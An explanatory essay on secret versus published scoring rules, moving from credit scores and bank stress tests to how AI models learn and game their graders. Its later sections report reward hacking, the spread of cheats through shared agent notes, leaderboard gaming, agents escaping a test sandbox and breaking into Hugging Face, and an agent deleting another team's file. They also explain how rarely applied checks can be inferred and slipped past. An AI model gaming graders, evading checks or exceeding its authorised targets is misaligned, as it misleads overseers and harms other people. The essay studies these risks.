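Many measurers keep this year's rule secret while people know last year's. For instance, a university may publish its past admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. The latest rule counts most, and each earlier one counts γ times as much as the one after it (γ is between 0 and 1). The measurer judges people one at a time, learns after each verdict whether it was right, and can then adjust its rule.

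In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the measurer's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ). That is twice as many mistakes if people have short memories and γ is 0.5, and ten times as many if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of starting positions from which people can end up looking the same.

Under a published rule, people who have no hope of approval have no reason to change, so the measurer sees them as they are. If they aim at last year's rule instead, they may change their features and still be rejected. When the measurer then makes a mistake, it can't tell what sort of person it misjudged, so the rule is harder to correct.

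These are worst-case results for a measurer that is still learning, so we can infer little from them about the average year. Shao and colleagues also assume that at least one of the measurer's available rules would judge everyone correctly, and that the measurer doesn't randomize. Still, the result shows a drawback of replacing a rule often to stay ahead of intermediaries, since many people will keep responding to the old one.

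### SCHUFA

A measurer may keep its rule secret even if publishing it would make its decisions more accurate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that secrecy helps decision-makers avoid accountability, because their errors often harm other people, who can't see whether those errors were avoidable. A company may also want to stop competitors from copying its work.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, said it kept its formula secret because of competition and the risk of manipulation. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), an article in the banking journal *bank und markt*, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted this in 2014. The court reasoned that competitors could copy a published method and that publication would make the scores worse at predicting who pays.

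#### What the crowd learned

OpenSCHUFA, the campaign to infer the formula from donated data, began in early 2018. Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018), one of the two organizers, reported that by November people had used the campaign's website to send SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests for their data. Only about 3,000 of these people passed the results on to the campaign.

Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the reports. The other organizer, AlgorithmWatch, says in *SCHUFA, a black box* that some people had rather poor scores although SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as unpaid debts. SCHUFA also used several versions of its scores at the same time, and in one case two versions differed by up to 10 percent for the same kind of business. A person's result could therefore depend on which version a bank had bought.

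SCHUFA had at most three pieces of information on almost a quarter of the donors. Age, gender and frequent moves seemed to affect the score, and young men often did worse. But Open Knowledge Foundation Germany could not say how much each factor counted, or whether SCHUFA used it directly. bank und markt replied that other statistics also show young men having more debt problems, and that requiring more information about each person would shut young people out of credit.

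The campaign did not uncover the formula. bank und markt blamed the small sample, which SCHUFA put at 0.0042 percent of the people in its files. That percentage means little, because if the score had been a plain weighted sum of 250 features and each report had shown all of them, 251 sufficiently varied reports would in principle have been enough to recover it.

The actual system was harder to infer. Slides by Blasek (2025) describe more than 250 criteria across six scores for different industries. If each criterion had ten ranges with separate point values, as in the IRS formula, there would be about 2,500 values to find, and the campaign had only about 3,000 reports. The donors also came mainly from certain social circles, so some features may have varied little among them. The organizers had planned to recruit people from the missing groups, but after the EU's data protection law took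 effect in May 2018, SCHUFA gave people much less data, and the campaign could no longer use new reports.

#### What SCHUFA published

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score with a published formula. People get points for each of twelve criteria, and the points add up to a total between 100 and 999. People can calculate their own score, and companies see the same number.

SCHUFA gives two main reasons for the change. Its previous scores dated from 2016, and since then people had begun to take out more small loans and use more comparison websites. It also says that people want transparency and control over their data. The company says in its FAQ that it could publish the formula because it had reduced the number of scores and criteria.

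Nobody had worked out SCHUFA's old formula, and the one it published was new, so the crowd can't be credited with forcing this change. According to Blasek, SCHUFA says it began moving towards transparency in 2022, inspired by a government advisory council's 2018 report on scoring. The campaign claimed some credit for that report, so the campaign may have influenced the change indirectly. SCHUFA also faced legal pressure. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract, which gives people a right to challenge it. A new German law on scoring followed, with effect from November 2026.

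Advisers can no longer sell SCHUFA's scoring formula now that it is public, but they are still in business. Fiedler (2026) suggests in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that financial brokers can now advise clients on their scores, and SCHUFA's partner bonify offers tips for a better credit rating.

#### The first complaints

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) examined complaints that its member organizations received between March and May 2026. In its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people report that their scores fell when the new system arrived, although their finances had not changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts scored 695 points. Others asked SCHUFA for an explanation and received only general information.

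Advisers considered these cases especially striking, so we can't infer from them how common such problems are. But they are evidence that people can be puzzled even when the formula is published. Someone who can add up the twelve results may still not know why they did better under the old system, because SCHUFA never published the old formula.

Some people also objected to the criteria. One complained of losing points for switching providers to save money. Biallo (2026) reports that, according to SCHUFA, the score doesn't use a person's age but does use the age of their oldest credit card. A 22-year-old can't have had one for long. Several people told the consumer organizations that they felt forced to consider the score when choosing a provider or signing a contract. Someone who keeps an expensive bank account to protect their points pays more without becoming any more likely to repay a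 loan.

The Federal Court of Justice expected this kind of behaviour to weaken a published score. Whether it has done so depends on how many people adapt and how much their changes affect the result. SCHUFA could check whether people with the same number of points default more often in later years than just after the launch. A general rise in defaults would not be enough evidence, since a recession could also cause one.

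### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators face a similar choice with their stress test models. Each year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in an imagined recession and uses the estimates to decide how much capital they must hold. It publishes the scenario but has traditionally kept important details of its models secret. If a bank knew that a model underestimated the losses on a certain kind of loan, it could make more of those loans and still do well on the test. Many banks might do the same, so one error in the model could affect the whole system.

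The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams accept that secrecy discourages this kind of gaming, but they showed in 2023 that it can also discourage lending that would benefit society. Suppose a bank would earn $10 million from a set of loans if it passed the test, but would lose $40 million if the loans made it fail. If it thinks there is a 30 percent chance of failing, its expected result is

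0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $40 million = −$5 million,

so it won't make the loans. If it could see the model, it would make them whenever they would pass. Whether that is good for the public depends on how often the model passes loans that it should have failed.

The regulator can reduce that risk by publishing the model and raising the standard for a pass. Leitner and Williams found that publishing is better than secrecy when the regulator can set the standard and is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics. Secrecy is more attractive when the regulator knows the banks well and the main danger is that they will exploit errors in the model.

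Pooling is a smaller threat here than in consumer credit, because a few dozen banks take the test and each gets one set of results a year. The results are detailed, but an adviser would still need years to collect many of them, and the Federal Reserve can change its models in the meantime. The argument for publishing therefore depends more on the harm of keeping banks uncertain than on the likelihood of a leak.

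In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite public comment on them and on its scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to keep the banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027, giving it time to consider the comments before calculating new requirements.

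## AI systems as learners that pool feedback

Each of the few dozen banks that take the Federal Reserve's stress test gets one set of results a year, while an AI model can get a million scores in a single training run. These scores come from a grader, the program, model or person whose scores a developer uses to train or select an AI system. The developer is the measurer, and the hidden criterion is anything that affects the grader's scores but that nobody has told the model about.

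### Training, shared notes and mass advice

Developers train models on graded attempts with a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In a common form, the adjustment is

change in weights = η × (R − b) × ∇ log p.

Here R is the attempt's score, b is the average score of comparable attempts, and p is the probability that the model would produce that attempt. ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely, and η sets the step size. The update makes attempts more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it.

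A tax adviser has to collect clients' verdicts, draw a conclusion from them and persuade the clients to act on it. Training does all of this in one step, with the model as both client and intermediary. Every copy of the model runs on the same weights, so a change made after one attempt applies to all of them. In the American experiment with visits to employers, news of a visit reached the same preparer's other clients but showed no sign of spreading through the whole firm, a barrier that copies of a model don't have.

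AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can also pool feedback without training. Developers often run many agents in parallel and let them read a shared record of each other's work. The models' weights stay the same, so a discovery helps only the agents that read about it. But one clear note may be enough to change how those agents act, while training usually needs many graded attempts to establish a habit.

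An assistant with millions of users could also act as a consultant to all of them, but it rarely learns the verdict. If it helps somebody fill in a tax return, for example, the audit comes years after the conversation, so the assistant has the same gap in its data as TurboTax. Even if the user comes back and mentions the audit, a memory that covers only that user's conversations helps nobody else. To pool outcomes across users, the developer would have to train on them or store them where the assistant can look them up. Privacy law or the developer's own promises may prevent that.

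Where the developer can pool feedback, a low response rate would be enough. Suppose a million people get help with their tax returns and 1 percent later report whether the authority audited them. That makes 10,000 outcomes, well above the roughly 2,700 returns needed to detect a doubled audit risk in the earlier example. People are more likely to report an audit than an uneventful year, but this matters little if it is equally true of people with high and low travel expenses.

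An AI assistant can pass on what others have inferred without seeing any outcomes itself. A model trained on forum posts about Chase can explain the 5/24 rule to every customer who asks. Such advice loses its value when users compete with one another, as it did for web pages rewritten for AI answer engines.

### A check on one task in 1,000

The number of attempts matters a lot when a criterion is rare. Suppose a grader applies an extra check to one task in 1,000. A person who does 200 tasks a year encounters it once in five years on average, and has a 37 percent chance of not encountering it in that time. In a training run with a million graded attempts, the check applies about 1,000 times.

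If it takes 50 encounters to work out what the check looks for, different learners need very different amounts of time:

| Learner | Encounters with the check | Time to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 200 tasks a year | 1 every five years | 250 years |
| An adviser with 1,000 such clients | 200 a year | 3 months |
| 100 agents that share notes, each doing 200 tasks a day | 20 a day | 2.5 days |
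| A training run of a million attempts in 30 days | 1,000 a month | 1.5 days |
| An assistant that learns the outcomes of a million people, each doing 200 tasks a year | 200,000 a year | 2 hours |

These times assume that every encounter provides new information. Attempts by copies of one model tend to resemble each other, so the formula for similar clients also applies to them. If the correlation between encounters is 0.01, 1,000 of them provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones. To learn about a check, the model also has to do what the check is meant to catch. If it takes a forbidden shortcut in 1 percent of its attempts, the check will catch that shortcut only about ten times in the whole run.

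What a model learns in training also depends on how the developer chooses which tasks to check. If the developer checks only tasks above a certain length, the model can learn to take the shortcut on short tasks and work honestly on long ones. If the developer picks tasks at random, the model can learn only the odds of being checked. Those odds may still favour the shortcut. If the shortcut gains one point whenever the check doesn't apply, the penalty for getting caught has to be about 1,000 points before honest work scores higher on average.

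### Fitting a grader without understanding it

An accountant who has worked out an audit rule can usually state it, but a model can adapt to a grader without containing anything that corresponds to the grader's rule, because training adjusts the model's weights using the score and not the reason for it.

Suppose a grader gives one extra point to answers that open with a compliment. The model writes two equally good answers to the same question. The one with the compliment scores 8 and the other scores 7, so the average is 7.5. Training makes the kind of answer that scored above average more likely and the kind that scored below average less likely. After enough questions, nearly every answer will open with a compliment, although the model doesn't have to represent that the grader likes them. This is still gaming as Bambauer and Zarsky define it, since the score has risen without any improvement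 in quality.

A developer therefore can't rely on asking the model what the grader rewards. An adviser who hears that a rule has changed can stop using it the same day, but a model that has learned to give compliments keeps giving them until further training removes the habit, even if the developer has fixed the grader so that it no longer rewards them.

Habits can also spread to tasks that the grader never scored. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In that study, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. By contrast, a taxpayer who learns to file in August to avoid an audit doesn't usually become less honest about everything else.

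### How a cheat spreads between agents

The best evidence on shared notes comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Reward hacking means gaming a grader, which in these experiments meant cheating on a task to get past an automated check.

Agents working alone cheated in 7 percent of cases. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced that difference to one sentence in the instructions, so sharing didn't cause it. Sharing had a large effect once the record had entries, and 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

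A few inventive agents can therefore affect a whole team. If each of 20 agents had an independent 7 percent chance of finding a cheat, the chance that at least one did would be 77 percent, and the others could then read about it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The effect also outlasted the original task. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

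Most of these agents, however, copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, whereas an accountant who sees a trick fail warns other clients against it. Even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34 percent cheated. The label made some difference, since nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but much of the spread looks like imitation. A measurer can't stop it just by rejecting the first cheat, though agents that repeat a known trick should be fairly easy to catch.

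### What choosing between versions gives away

A developer can keep a test out of training and still leak information about it. Suppose the developer uses the test only to choose which of k versions of a model to release. The choice has k possible results, so it can reveal at most

log₂(k) bits

about the test, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing among eight versions reveals up to 3 bits. A developer who does this every month reveals up to 36 bits a year.

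Training on a criterion reveals much more, even if the criterion seldom applies. The average information in one attempt is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

where q is the chance that the attempt fails the check. For q = 0.001 this is only 0.0114 bits, because a pass is nearly certain and so tells the learner almost nothing. But a million attempts can still reveal about 11,400 bits.

If a criterion affects neither training nor the choice of version, the model gets no feedback about it, however long the developer uses it. The model could still learn about the criterion from a leaked document in its training data, rather than by inferring it from verdicts.

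A developer will seldom reveal the full 36 bits by choosing versions, because that would require eight versions with an equal chance of winning each month and a choice that depended only on the hidden test. The leak can still matter if somebody designs the versions to probe the test, since 36 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle single out one rule among 69 billion. People who see the scores themselves learn more than the choice reveals, because a score with 10,000 possible values can carry up to about 13 bits.

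### Baidu's thirty accounts

Developers can also be measured themselves, when an outside organization ranks their models. In one early case, a developer pooled feedback from accounts it controlled in the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognizing objects in pictures. Teams sent their programs' answers to a server, which compared them with hidden labels and returned a score. The rules allowed each team two submissions a week.

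The organisers' statement (ImageNet, 2015) reports that a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. A team that kept to the limit could have made about 47. The Baidu team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March. Under the limit, 40 submissions would have taken 20 weeks.

The organisers described two ways to benefit from this. A team could submit many nearly identical programs and keep the one that happened to do best. It could also decide what to work on next by looking at what raised its score on the hidden test. Small advantages mattered because the companies' error rates were close. The Register (2015) gives 4.58 percent for Baidu, 4.8 percent for Google and 4.94 percent for Microsoft.

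By a rough calculation, luck alone could make the best of 200 submissions look about 0.18 percentage points better than it really was, compared with Baidu's lead over Google of 0.22 points. The test had 100,000 images, so an error rate of 4.58 percent has a standard error of about 0.066 points. If the 200 programs were equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, the luckiest would beat its true accuracy by about 2.75 standard errors. In practice, similar programs make mostly the same mistakes, so Baidu probably gained much less from luck. It is harder to say how much it gained from using the test to guide its research.

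The organisers asked the team not to submit anything more for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu dismissed him after an internal inquiry, and Wu then told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A later ranking, Chatbot Arena, had an undisclosed policy that let some companies do much of what Baidu had needed extra accounts to do. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. The hidden criterion is what the voters like, which the organisers couldn't publish because nobody had written it down.

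*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests between 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, so they had a stake in the findings.

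To see what a company could gain from multiple submissions, researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions scored 1,097 and 1,059.

The gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if that is a 95 percent margin. The highest of 27 random draws lies about two standard errors above the mean on average, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. That limit would reduce the expected gain from luck among identical copies to about 9 points, and the most that one choice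 can reveal about the voters from 4.8 bits to 1.6.

Companies also received very different amounts of feedback. On some days, the site put a single model from Google or OpenAI into 34 percent of the contests, but it never put one from the small company Reka into more than 3.3 percent. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. By the formula T = m/(N·r), a company with ten times as much feedback can learn the voters' tastes in a tenth of the time.

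A model can learn these tastes. The researchers trained versions of one model on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. They then compared the versions on ArenaHard, a set of test questions drawn from Arena requests, whose results closely track the site's ranking. The model won 23.5 percent of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9 percent when 70 percent of the data came from the Arena. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

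Part of this gain may be real improvement, because a model that practises on the kinds of request people make should get better at answering them. But a general improvement should also have raised its results on the other tasks. The experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of appealing to the judges' tastes. It does show that a developer can more than double a model's success with a particular judge without making it much better at anything else.

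### Games with unstated goals

A learner can uncover a secret sooner by seeing more verdicts or by needing fewer of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems need fewer. It is a collection of original computer games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, and must work out from the results what each action does and what counts as winning.

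Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. To rule out lucky wins, the designers ran programs that played at random for up to a million steps and required that these programs never solve a later level. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a player that tries everything gets a low score. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

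By September they had improved a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9 percent on an adapted setup that also preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November result of 70.3 percent on the standard setup for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and another review by Mowshowitz gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, from a run on the adapted setup, and 97.7 percent for Fable 5.2.

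The gap between the two setups shows how much scores depend on keeping what has already been learned. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A player that has to reconstruct its reasoning after every move is like an accountant who keeps short notes on each client but forgets how those notes led to a conclusion. Retention can't explain the whole improvement, though, because scores also rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent on the standard setup.

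GPT-6 Astra also needed less experience than people did, which means a smaller m in the terms used for tax and credit rules. In its runs on the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average.

Developers may have raised some of these scores by training on similar games. ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with two earlier versions of the benchmark. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like the published examples, solve them, check the solutions and train on the ones that work. The model then has practice on puzzles much like the private ones, even though the developer never sees those. While solving one of the earlier tests, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours the benchmark assigns to those numbers.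 The instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player discovers the rules of games, and its designers want the player to win. The games are also easier to study than an audit rule, because the same action in the same position always has the same result and a player can experiment as much as it likes, though doing so lowers its score. A taxpayer trying to uncover an audit rule faces chance, long delays and penalties. The benchmark shows that leading models can work out an unstated goal from very little feedback when that feedback is reliable, but not that they would use such a discovery to get a verdict they hadn't earned.

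### Whether capable models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of every variant. A run counted as cheating if the agent tampered with the scorer, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, assigned to free storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

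Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA give these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

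The difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent could easily be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and has the lowest cheating rate, so a model can be very good at finding rules without cheating often.

A model with a low rate on this test could still game its graders in subtler ways. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant. This is one reviewer's impression, but it doesn't contradict Gray Swan's figure. An agent that pads a report with whatever graders tend to like would probably count as honest on Gray Swan's test, because it hasn't tampered with anything or crossed a boundary.

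Earlier in 2026, models often cheated in tests of what they can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In July, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Telling the models firmly not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Many of the models evidently responded to being told clearly what the measurer wanted. But eight still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often after a warning than without one.

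Agents can also take a secret instead of inferring it, as KPMG did with the PCAOB's inspection list. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

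A developer that tests its own product has reason to want a good result, and it can use the test to choose which version to release. Gray Swan's low rates for OpenAI's later models are more independent evidence of improvement than a developer's own tests would be. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but it publishes a result for every model it tests, which gives developers a little feedback each time. This should reveal little about the scenarios as long as developers can't submit dozens of versions and see how each one does.

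### What a developer can do that a tax authority cannot

One argument against applying the lesson of tax preparers to AI is that developers have control over the learner. A tax authority has to accept taxpayers' motives as they are, but a developer can change a model's weights, and so may be able to train it to do what people mean even when a shortcut would score higher. Such a model could know the grader's rule without gaming it, just as an honest accountant can know the audit rule. The fall in cheating between recent models suggests that this kind of training can work.

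The developer still needs a grader to tell intended behaviour from behaviour that only looks like it, and training also fits the model to that grader's quirks. If the grader mistakes a confident report for a completed task in 2 percent of cases, training will reward those reports along with the honest ones. To detect this, the developer needs a second measure that was not used to train or choose the model. That measure becomes a little less independent each time the developer uses it to decide what to change.

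AI can also reduce the human work that checking requires. A developer may apply a check to only one task in 1,000 because people have to carry it out. A shortcut that gains one point if missed is then a net gain on average unless the penalty is nearly 1,000 points. If an AI reviewer can read every attempt and catches 90 percent of the shortcuts, a penalty above about 0.11 points makes the same shortcut a net loss. The model may learn everything about such a check and still have little to gain. But if the 10 percent of shortcuts that the reviewer misses have something in common, training will favour shortcuts of that kind, and the reviewer's catch rate will fall even though the reviewer hasn't changed.

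Developers can respond by replacing graders, just as examiners can use language models to draft new questions. In the example of the rare check, the model needed 50,000 attempts to meet the check 50 times. If the developer replaced the check every 25,000 attempts, the model would meet each version only 25 times. An AI system could write new versions much faster than people could, and the developer would not have to reuse old ones. The lender with four rules was eventually defeated because it reused them.

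New graders help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each grader has an individual quirk that typically shifts a score by 5 points, and all of them share a quirk that adds 3 points to long answers. If a developer averages the scores of 25 graders, the individual quirks typically shift the average by only about 1 point, but the shared one still adds 3 points to long answers. Graders that run on the same underlying model are especially likely to share quirks. If they share this one, a developer could replace the graders every day and training would still reward long answers.
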